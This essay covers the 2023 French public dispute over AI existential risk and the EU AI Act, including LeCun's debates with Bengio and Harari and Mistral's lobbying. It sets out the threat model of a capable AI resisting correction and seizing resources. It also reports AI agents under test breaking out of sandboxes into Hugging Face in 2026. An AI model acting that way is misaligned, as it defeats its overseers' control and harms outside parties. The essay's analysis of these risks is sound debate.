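# The French public dispute over existential risk from AI in 2023

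## The background: two open letters and a European law

In 2023 French scientists, company founders, politicians and campaigners argued in public over whether artificial intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. They also argued over whether the European Union should regulate the most general AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Many people took part in both arguments, and the two were often mixed, but a person's view on one does not determine their view on the other. For example, someone can dismiss the risk of extinction and still want strict rules for AI companies.

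An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Two short texts in English, both from American non-profits, brought the idea into the news in spring 2023.

### The pause letter

The earlier text was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter. Its web page is dated 22 March 2023, but it became public on 29 March, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, two weeks before the letter became public. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree to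 a pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The proposed pause was narrower than many people took it to be. Two days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to halt AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale. The second half of the letter, which drew less notice, listed lasting measures: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of very large computing facilities, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These measures resemble the European law much more than the six-month pause does.

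One paragraph of the letter raises concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A signature therefore does not prove that the signer feared extinction. The best-known signatories were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio wrote on his website that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration in the field had changed his mind. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

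French academics signed early. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog copy of the list from that March, includes Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. It also includes Raja Chatila, emeritus professor of AI, robotics and technology ethics at Sorbonne University; his Sorbonne colleague Vincent Corruble; Malik Ghallab of the CNRS, the national research centre; Marc Shapiro of Inria, the national institute for computer science; Régis Sabbadin in Toulouse; Colin de la Higuera in Nantes; and the sociologist Dominique Boullier of Sciences Po. The list also has three French figures from outside the universities who worked on AI safety or governance: Lê Nguyên Hoang of the association Tournesol, Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society.

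The blog's copy and the list itself are both untidy. The copy names several people twice, and the Future of Life Institute's page still gives an address for anyone listed by mistake. A second early copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from a Google group, also has most of the French names, including Sifakis and Chatila, so a copying error is unlikely in their case.

### The extinction statement

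The other text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023 and was one sentence long. It declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or a law, or describe how AI might cause extinction. The Center explained in a preamble that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the statement short to help them speak up and to show how many agreed.

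Those who agreed included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the heads of the companies building it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had been in Paris the week before. Le Progrès Égyptien reported that he and President Emmanuel Macron had discussed how to balance protection with the benefits of the technology.

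The French presence was smaller on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* than on the pause letter. A copy of the statement from 31 May 2023 lists Corruble again, along with Mounîm El-Yacoubi of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the philosopher Franck Varenne of Rouen. Sifakis is among the leading names on the Center's current page but not in the May copy, so he may have signed after the launch. His absence is weak evidence, though, because the copy stops at a "Show More" button. The names are more reliable than those on the pause letter because the Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

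Around twenty academics at French institutions were on the early list of signatories to the pause letter, and a handful signed the extinction statement. This shows that the worry had respectable adherents in France, but the signatories were far too few, and too self-selected, to indicate what most French computer scientists thought.

### The argument for existential risk

The argument behind both texts goes roughly like this. Companies are trying to build systems that do most intellectual work better than people can, including planning, persuasion and programming. Developers train such a system on examples and rewards rather than writing out its goals, so the goal it ends up pursuing may differ from the one they intended, in ways that their tests miss. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more money, computing power and access to other machines. A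 capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction. If it were also better at strategy than the people overseeing it, they might fail to stop it, and they might not get a second try. Every step is open to dispute, and LeCun challenged the argument on how close such systems are, whether they would seek control at all, and whether engineers could make them safe by design.

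### The AI Act up to June 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*), a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The draft graded legal duties according to how an AI system is used. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to allow others, such as sorting job applications, only under strict requirements on data quality and documentation. Most everyday software would carry no new duties.

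This scheme works well for a program with one purpose but less well for a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and other companies can adapt to many tasks. The same model may draft birthday greetings in one product and assess loan applications in another. The 2021 draft did not mention such models.

The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, acted first to fill the gap. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. The position, announced in *Council of EU* (2022), included new provisions on "general purpose AI", meaning systems with many possible uses. Some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk product. But the Council left the details to a later legal act, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

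The European Parliament went further in May 2023, when its committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for what the European Parliament's *AI Act* called tailor-made regimes for general-purpose AI and foundation models. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, according to *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023), a notice from EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers. The European Parliament's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI* reports a vote of 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

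*Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, an op-ed in *Le Monde* by fourteen AI specialists, among them Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), summarizes the duties the Parliament wanted to place on developers of foundation models. The specialists supported these duties, so their summary is favorable. Developers would have to look for risks and reduce them, and give the companies that build on their models full and understandable documentation. Independent experts would test each model before it went on the market and periodically afterwards.

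### Regulating a model and regulating its use

Suppose a small firm builds a tool for hospitals on top of a large company's model. If the law covers only the use, the small firm has to show that the tool is safe, although it did not train the model and cannot see how it works. If the law also covers the model, the large company has to do part of that work before anyone knows what the model will be used for. Bengio and colleagues thought that covering only the use would be unfair to European industry, because manufacturers would be responsible for faults in the models they used while the models' makers bore no responsibility. In the autumn, French companies and ministers argued instead that the danger lies in particular applications, and that duties on models would weigh most on young European developers trying to catch up with American ones.

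The choice also matters for existential risk. If the danger comes from what a system can do, whatever its official purpose, a law that sorts products by purpose will miss it. People who feared extinction therefore had their own reason to want rules for models, but in France people often gave other reasons. The *Le Monde* op-ed, which Bengio co-wrote, discusses disinformation, fraud, cybersecurity accidents and the danger to democracy, but does not mention extinction.

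### The trilogue

Once the Parliament and the Council each had a position, the trilogue could begin. In a trilogue, negotiators for the two institutions, joined by the Commission, work out a common text in private, and both institutions then vote on it. A government that dislikes something the Parliament has voted for can use this stage to remove it if enough other governments agree. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), objected that such secrecy favours lobbyists with the money and contacts to follow the talks. Bareis was writing against the technology companies during the dispute, but the point about access applies to any closed negotiation. The secrecy also limits what anyone can now establish about who persuaded whom.

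### The people and the dates

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, was the most prominent critic of the extinction argument. Bengio, the Paris-born founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, was the argument's most prominent French-speaking defender. The two are old colleagues and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton.

In the spring of 2023, Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that builds foundation models, and became its chief executive. Cédric O was Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and later advised Mistral. Macron wanted France to have its own AI companies, and his government represented France in the Council. Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister, was the European commissioner in charge of the AI Act. EffiSciences, a French association, taught students about AI safety and took the extinction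 argument seriously.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | The pause letter becomes public | DW |
| Early May | Hinton leaves Google and warns of the dangers of AI | Le Progrès Égyptien |
| May | Two committees of the European Parliament back rules for foundation models | European Parliament |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Center for AI Safety |
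| 14 June | The full Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue can start | EFDPO |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI in the United States | Bengio and colleagues |
| 10 November | The trilogue stalls when France, Germany and Italy oppose tighter rules for foundation models | Verfassungsblog |
| 27 November | Fourteen specialists defend binding rules in *Le Monde* | Bengio and colleagues |
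| 9 December | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement after three days of talks | Council of the EU |

### Three kinds of evidence

The dispute left behind press statements, records and polls. Interviews, debates and op-eds show what position someone was willing to defend in public on a given day, but not their motive. A Meta scientist who dismisses the danger, or a start-up founder who warns against regulation, may be sincere and also have a financial interest in the outcome.

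Letters, negotiating papers and lobbying registers are better evidence of what people did, such as who signed, who met whom and which wording a government proposed. But they cover only what somebody disclosed or leaked, and because the trilogue was closed, the gaps are large. If a register doesn't list a meeting, the meeting may not have taken place, or nobody may have declared it.

Polls reach people who never signed anything or gave an interview, but their weakness is the wording of the questions. Someone who says they are worried about AI may be thinking of jobs or faked videos, and a question that mentions extinction can produce a very different figure from the same public in the same week.

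## Interviews, debates and op-eds: what LeCun and his opponents argued

On 28 April 2023 *Le Monde* ran an interview with LeCun and Bengio. According to the French computing society's bulletin (Société informatique de France, 2023), LeCun expected machine intelligence to bring "un nouveau siècle des Lumières" (a new age of Enlightenment), while Bengio feared a loss of control.

LeCun told Grallet and Pons (2023) that he had no doubt machines would become as intelligent as people. He was speaking in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, a debate that the magazine *Le Point* organised in May 2023. But he denied that such machines would threaten humanity. He had several separate reasons, some of which have held up much better than others.

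### Language models as a dead end

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text one word at a time, adding each new word to the input for the next. LeCun thinks such a system has no real grasp of the world the words describe, so it invents things and engineers cannot reliably steer it. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported from a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June that LeCun agreed with those worried about AI that existing language models were not safe. But he expected developers to abandon them almost completely within a few years, and he thought people were wrong to imagine that a future superintelligence would resemble them.

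LeCun quantified the claim in an interview with TIME in January 2024. A large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, so the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times more. The interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child's data contains only the basics of a three-dimensional world. LeCun answered that most human knowledge never gets written down. He has a point, but the calculation is weaker than it looks, because most of what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next.

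LeCun wanted to replace language models with systems that learn how the world works and can plan. Meta presented the first step, I-JEPA, at the Paris event. The model is trained on pictures with large blocks hidden, and it predicts an abstract description of what is missing instead of every pixel. But if this research programme succeeds, it will produce a machine that has goals and plans how to reach them, which is the kind of machine the extinction argument is about. Doubts about today's models could suggest that the danger was further away, but LeCun needed other arguments to show that it would never come.

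### The wish to dominate

At the Paris event, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He called fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and explained this more fully in a 2023 TIME interview (*Yann LeCun*). He argued that humans like to dominate because evolution made them a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are clever but not social, so they have no use for dominance and do not seek it. He added that among people, too, the cleverest are rarely the ones who want to lead.

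When LeCun repeated this in 2024, TIME's interviewer pointed out that the people who want to dominate are the ones who end up in power, and that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. LeCun replied that engineers set an AI system's goals and would be stupid to include domination among them.

That is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious, but the extinction argument assumes only that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Bengio has increasingly emphasized this point. By October 2025 he was warning of machines with "preservation goals" of their own, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

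LeCun came close to granting the premise in *Le Point*. He told Grallet and Pons that a machine that can plan will have something like emotions, because emotions are often anticipations of a good or bad outcome. His example was fear, which makes people look for ways out of a dangerous situation. A machine that looks for ways out of situations that threaten its goal might well count being switched off as such a situation.

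LeCun's solution was to hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce an output that violated them. He told TIME that choosing these guardrails was easier than people thought, since it was "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". The comparison is not very reassuring, because people often find loopholes in laws and legislators usually close them after the harm is done.

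### Testing, off switches and turbojets

LeCun also trusted developers to stop in time. He said in Paris that an AI system would run in a data center with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". According to Kahn's report, he told the same audience that people "are not stupid enough" to hand unlimited power to systems that nobody had tested thoroughly in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments where a program can run without affecting anything outside.

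His favorite comparison was with aircraft. He argued that asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe would have been pointless because nobody had invented one, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. Human-level AI does not exist yet either, so he was not surprised that people could not describe how to make it safe. In an editor's note under a version of this argument, TIME wrote that the trial and error that made flying safe had killed thousands of passengers. Aircraft engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, but those who feared extinction doubted that AI developers would get to learn from the worst failure.

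Bengio's reply was mostly about the burden of proof. In the website post explaining why he had signed the pause letter, he wrote that nobody, however expert, could be certain that such powerful tools would not be used in catastrophic ways. He wanted credible grounds for safety before companies went further, while LeCun wanted a credible design for a dangerous machine before anyone restricted research. Neither man could meet the other's demand in 2023 because the machine did not exist.

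### Open models and the motives of rivals

LeCun did want some regulation. "I'm all for regulating products that get in the hands of people," he said in a broadcast that Fortune (2023) quoted, but he saw no point in regulating research and development. He held this view because he feared that a handful of companies in the United States and China would control all the AI assistants, from which he expected people to get most of their information. He thought this would be disastrous for democracy and cultural diversity. He wanted open models that people around the world could inspect and improve, as they do with Wikipedia.

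In the autumn he accused the leaders of rival companies of bringing that disaster about. *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (Love, 2023) reports his claim that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were engaged in "massive corporate lobbying". (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* names Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI in place of Amodei.) He added that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were giving the lobbyists ammunition. The same month he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview reposted by Today in the Markets, that the companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, here by making compliance too expensive for newcomers.

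It was reasonable to suspect the companies of self-interest. OpenAI and Microsoft had backed a licensing system for training very large models, which would have suited companies that could afford a license. But a company can have a selfish reason to warn of a real danger. The accusation also fits the academics poorly, since Hinton had resigned from Google so he could speak freely, and Bengio ran a research institute.

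LeCun's employer had an interest too. Meta had made many of its models freely available, and licensing would have made this harder. It had tried to restrict its language model LLaMA to selected researchers, but the trained parameters leaked and anyone could then run it. Kahn thought it "probably no coincidence" that Meta's chief scientist defended open models. LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". The Decoder argued that he was sincere, since a scientist of his standing could work where he liked and he might have started Meta's open policy himself. LeCun's later account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* partly supports this. He recalls that Meta's leaders argued every week over whether to release Llama 2, and that he was strongly in favor, before Mark Zuckerberg decided to release it.

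One objection to open models is that criminals can download them too. LeCun told TIME that current models gave would-be makers of bioweapons nothing that a Google search would not, and he cited a study by the RAND Corporation. For future, smarter models he relied on "my good AI against your bad AI", much as societies rely on police and armies. The interviewer replied that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AI would not have if everyone could download the same models. LeCun responded that many Americans own powerful weapons anyway. When the interviewer asked, "And that's going well?", LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI, which did not answer the point about monopoly.

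### The debate with Harari in *Le Point*

*Le Point* brought LeCun and Harari together by video, with LeCun in New York and Harari in Jerusalem. Someone posted the full English text of the exchange to a code-sharing site on 18 May 2023. Harari, who had signed the pause letter, focused mostly on what people would do with AI.

LeCun compared AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill. Harari replied that a knife cannot decide which. He said AI is the first tool that can make decisions in place of people, and that they may not have time to learn from their mistakes with it. Industrial societies, he argued, went through Nazism, Communism and two world wars before they learned to manage the technology of the last century, and they survived only because it was too weak to destroy everyone.

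LeCun then cited the printing press, which split Europe along religious lines in the 16th century but also brought science, the Enlightenment and democracy. Harari accepted this history but counted the wars of religion and European imperialism among the harms. He said the press was not powerful enough to wipe out humanity, but another round of religious wars, fought with AI and nuclear bombs, might be. The comparison supports LeCun's argument less than he seems to have thought. It shows that a disruptive technology can turn out well in the end, which Harari did not deny, but not whether AI would leave room for recovery.

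LeCun complained that governments had been slow to act on social networks. He said Facebook had asked democratic governments several years earlier to define acceptable content, and "the answer was crickets". Only Macron's government discussed it, and no law followed. Harari replied, "What you just described shows that society needs time." He argued that democracies had taken years to understand social media and would need years to understand the new tools, so companies should release them more slowly. LeCun had just said that companies should deploy large systems slowly and under the scrutiny of governments and the public. They were closer on this point than either acknowledged, but they still disagreed about a pause in research, which LeCun thought useless.

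For much of the debate, LeCun and Harari were answering different questions. When the interviewers asked whether faked videos endangered democracy and justified a pause, LeCun replied that it was ridiculous to think a superintelligent system would take over the world the minute someone turned it on. Harari had not mentioned such a system. He feared that machines able to hold a conversation better than any human would win people's trust and then nudge their politics in whatever direction the machines' owners wanted. He thought democracy was a conversation, and that anyone who could hijack the conversation could destroy it. LeCun's points about off switches and orangutans don't address that danger, because the wish to dominate would come from the people controlling the machines. His argument for open models is more relevant, since he wanted a great many people to vet these systems so that no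 single company owned them.

Harari also raised a case much nearer to the extinction argument. He said Facebook's software had the goal of increasing traffic and discovered by itself that hate kept people on the site, although no manager had asked for hate. LeCun answered that this was true around 2015 but that the company had since redesigned the system. You measure the effects, he said, and "if the effects are bad, you correct". For Harari the correction came too late, since changing the software could not undo Trump's election. How far Facebook's software contributed to that election is open to dispute, but the example shows why Harari, who thinks some mistakes cannot be corrected, does not share LeCun's trust in correction after the fact.

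LeCun was also confident that countries that used AI to control their people would fall behind, as the Ottoman Empire did after it prohibited printing. Harari called this "wishful thinking" and pointed out that Nazi Germany was ahead of the West in rockets and jet aircraft.

### Bengio's case

Like LeCun, Bengio had spent his career building AI systems, and he told an interviewer that seeing AI turn into a possible threat had left him feeling "lost", as Taylor reported. He shared Harari's worry about democracy, and the two men discussed it on 24 May at an event in Montreal, which Harari joined online, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI*. Bengio also feared that people would lose control of the machines, a risk Harari mentioned only in passing.

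Bengio argued this against LeCun in person on 22 June, at the Munk Debate in Toronto. According to The Hub, the resolution was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* said that all four panelists were computer scientists and argued that social scientists and humanities scholars deserved an equal say.

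LeCun attributed part of the disagreement to a technical judgment. He told TIME that Hinton thought language models were smarter than LeCun did, and was more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. If he is right, better models should settle some of the argument, but not whether a more intelligent machine would try to take control.

### The scholars who rejected both camps

LeCun and Bengio agreed that human-level machines were coming, but several French writers thought this assumption was mistaken. The philosopher Daniel Andler told the World Policy Conference in 2023 that most AI professionals had long been content with programs for particular problems, and that language models had revived the old dream of a machine that truly thinks. That April, *Esprit*'s *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), an essay on the pause letter, granted that technology was outrunning regulation. But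 it argued that the letter described "un monde fictif" (a fictional world), because the letter treated a victory of artificial over human intelligence as possible and only a few technical improvements away.

The philosopher Gaspard Koenig thought the letter's signatories most feared an AI with some form of consciousness that would free itself from its creators and destroy life on earth. This reading is common, but the extinction argument does not depend on consciousness. Harari, who signed the letter, separated the two in *Le Point*, on the grounds that a chess program can beat everyone without feeling anything.

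Six lawyers and academics called for dropping the term "artificial intelligence" in *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !*, an op-ed published in Le Point on 27 June 2023. It begins with two invented job applicants who hold the same degree. Khadija is a mother from Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor department outside Paris, and lists oriental dance among her hobbies. Nicolas lives in the wealthy 7th arrondissement and plays volleyball. A recruiting program helps sort the applications, and only Nicolas gets an interview. They argue that the term makes people either enthusiastic or alarmed, whereas a court needs to know what the program did and who is responsible. They prefer "système algorithmique d'aide à la décision", an algorithmic system that supports decisions. They compare this with traffic law, which refers to land motor vehicles, so lawyers don't have to discuss the flying cars in *Blade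 Runner*.

The mathematician Philippe Besse, one of the six, returned to the theme a year later, in May 2024, in *La Croix* with a philosopher and a journalist. In *Intelligence artificielle*, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne complained that one side kept talking about machines taking control and the other about an AI that would save humanity. They wrote that science fiction should stay in the cinema. They thought the more likely danger was that people would become more like machines by dealing with them all day. They also listed errors and discrimination in health care, hiring, justice and credit, and the energy and water that large models consume.

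These op-eds make a strong case for attention to present harms, but a weak one against the extinction argument. That argument may distract people, as its critics say, but this is not evidence that it is false. The camps were also less separate than the op-eds suggest. Raja Chatila signed the pause letter in March and the attack on the term "AI" in June, and in November he and Bengio signed the op-ed in Le Monde for binding rules on foundation models.

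### LeCun's arguments after the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The break-in was the best known of several such incidents that year. In an interview that autumn, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed the sandboxes, which he said were "leaky and horribly designed".

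He may well be right about the sandboxes, but in 2023 they were his reason not to worry. He assured his audience in Paris that people were not stupid enough to skip careful testing in closed environments. The incidents damage this argument more than any other from 2023. By his own account, one of the world's leading laboratories built those environments badly. Even if such failures are preventable, people may not prevent them. The break-in also happened during a test, so a promise not to deploy unsafe systems would not have stopped it.

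The agents' actions bear less directly on whether AI would wish to dominate. If the agents were only doing what people had asked, as LeCun says, the break-in can be explained without a lust for power. But the extinction argument predicts something of this sort. It holds that a system with a limited goal will seek access nobody gave it because that access is useful. LeCun's point about orangutans does not answer this argument.

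Some of LeCun's claims about language models have held up better than others. He told TIME in 2024 that they could not really reason, or plan anything outside their training, which is hard to reconcile with agents that organise an attack on an outside company. His prediction that developers would abandon language models within a few years has failed so far. According to French Tech Journal, he complained to the journalist Steven Levy at the 2026 VivaTech trade fair in Paris that every laboratory was still pursuing them, and conceded that they were superhuman at translation and some coding. He still sees no path from them to human-level intelligence, and the break-ins do not refute that, though they do show that a system can cause trouble without reaching that level.

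The incidents are almost no evidence for or against his fear of a few companies controlling AI, since both closed and open laboratories can build leaky sandboxes. It is more relevant to that fear that Meta has since pulled back from open releases and that Chinese laboratories now make the leading open models. The incidents also don't show that extinction is likely, because breaking into a company is far easier than overpowering humanity.

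LeCun's account of his opponents' motives has become harder to follow. In May 2026 he said that chief executives had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as quoted in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). In his October interview with Forlini, he called warnings that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and Amodei "completely deluded". A week later Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued the opposite, that such warnings advertise the product's power. A company could frighten its customers and still gain from the laws that follow, but calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, which is a different charge from cynical lobbying.

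LeCun has left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), builds world models for industry. He has kept his opinions since leaving, which suggests that he held them sincerely in 2023, though his new company's prospects depend partly on his being right about language models.

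## Letters, position papers and official records: Mistral, Cédric O and Macron on the AI Act

LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research. In the second half of 2023, Mistral AI, Cédric O and eventually the French government argued for a similar approach in the negotiations over the AI Act.

### A start-up and a former minister

Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and his Mistral co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, at Meta. In May 2026 he testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. He said they founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 to counter an oligopoly they had watched forming from inside the big American companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

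Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who ran the health insurance start-up Alan, had shared this worry since the summer of 2022. According to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), he first proposed a non-profit backed by the French state, then joined Mensch's group and dropped that plan. He, his Alan co-founder Charles Gorintin and Cédric O became advisers to Mistral and major shareholders.

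O had helped found Macron's political movement, according to his Prairie Institute biography, and had advised the president before becoming digital minister in 2019. When O testified to a National Assembly inquiry on 13 May 2026, its chair, Philippe Latombe, said that O had become a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He was therefore advising Mistral throughout the campaign over foundation models.

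Mistral raised 105 million euros within weeks of its launch. Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI* reports that the state investment bank took part in that round and the next but kept the amounts confidential. So the French state had money in Mistral while its ministers were negotiating the rules for companies like it.

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and let anyone download and modify it. LeCun defended open models mainly as a safeguard for democracy. Mensch told the inquiry that releasing models for free was also a way to displace established companies.

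### The companies' letter

On 30 June 2023, two weeks after the European Parliament adopted its position, about 150 European companies published an open letter opposing the Parliament's rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that O was one of the initiators, along with René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. The companies predicted "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and a widening productivity gap with the United States. O wrote separately that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

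The Parliament's text was milder than that suggests. In March, its two lead negotiators had proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but the Parliament had dropped this by June. Besides the duties on risk, documentation and testing, developers of models that generate text or images would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The companies had some reason to worry about the work involved, since Stanford University researchers found that most developers fell well short of these requirements. But much of the shortfall came from developers not publishing information they already had.

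American companies were asking for much the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". In September Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Google's and Microsoft's lobbying against rules for models does not support Mistral's argument that such rules would help the American giants. The argument can still be right, since a cost that is minor for Google could bankrupt a start-up.

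### The programming language and the non-paper

The negotiations broke down on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy had come out against binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left a technical meeting early.

Mensch defended his company's position in a public statement that month. He wanted the AI Act to return to being a product safety law, and he compared a foundation model to a programming language. Governments punish people who write computer viruses, but they don't regulate the languages used to write them. In his 2026 testimony, O made the same argument about hammers, which no law regulates although hitting someone with one is illegal. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. Harari had given LeCun a similar reply about a knife.

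The programming language is the better comparison, because people do build many different products on one model. But a programming language has a published specification, so a programmer can find out exactly what each instruction does. A company that builds on a foundation model inherits abilities and faults that it may be unable to find.

About a week after the breakdown, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, an informal document used in negotiations between governments. They argued that the risks lay in the applications of AI rather than in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and a European body could check them. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could introduce them later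 if companies repeatedly broke the code.

"Mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction. Every developer would have to sign up to a code, but at first there would be no penalty for breaking it, except perhaps damage to the developer's reputation. The proposal did make one concession, because it required developers to publish model cards, and a strict version of Mensch's argument would have imposed no duties on a model's maker.

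### Macron and Breton

At the VivaTech technology fair in Paris in June 2023, before the companies published their letter, Macron supported regulation, preferably worldwide. But he warned against Europe starting with regulation while investing far less than the Americans and Chinese. On 17 November, with the trilogue negotiations stalled, he asked for regulation that was "controlled, not punitive".

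Macron's clearest statement came in Toulouse on 11 December, two days after negotiators reached a deal on the Act. He complained that Europe could choose to regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". He added that Britain, France's closest rival in Europe, would have no such rules for foundation models. Macron was arguing about industrial competition and did not claim that powerful models were safe. Someone who feared extinction from AI could agree with him about French industry and still want the rules.

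Breton, who had run large companies before he became a commissioner, took the opposite side. In late November he said Mistral's lobbying was normal and that the company was defending its business, not the general interest. When negotiators reached a deal, he called the AI Act "a launchpad for EU startups". Breton and Macron both claimed to be helping European companies. Breton expected one clear set of rules to give them a large market, while Macron expected the rules to come before the companies had developed.

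### The specialists' reply in *Le Monde*

The fourteen specialists, including Bengio, who answered in *Le Monde* on 27 November also appealed to the interests of industry. They opposed placing almost all the duties on the companies that build products on a model. They wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work.

They then applied this to French industry. French and European companies have succeeded for decades in aircraft, cars, medicine and energy by mastering critical functions and making them dependable. The specialists feared for that success if manufacturers alone had to answer for faults in the models they used.

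Bengio and colleagues doubted companies would follow a voluntary code. They also thought Europe would be retreating just as China, Britain and the United States were starting to act. They expected compliance to serve as a label of trust that would help new European developers such as Mistral sell their models in Europe and abroad.

The op-ed's point about liability is the strongest in the exchange, and Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages does not rebut it. The benefit of a label of trust is more speculative. The label would be valuable only if customers preferred a certified model to a better or cheaper one, and the op-ed contains no evidence that they do.

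The op-ed is the most important French text in favour of rules for models, but its argument does not depend on existential risk, even though Bengio had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. The specialists may have left extinction out because they disagreed about it, or because they thought French ministers would listen more readily to an argument about Airbus.

### What the December deal required

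The negotiators settled on two levels of duty for developers of what the final text of the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models". All of them must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also find and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

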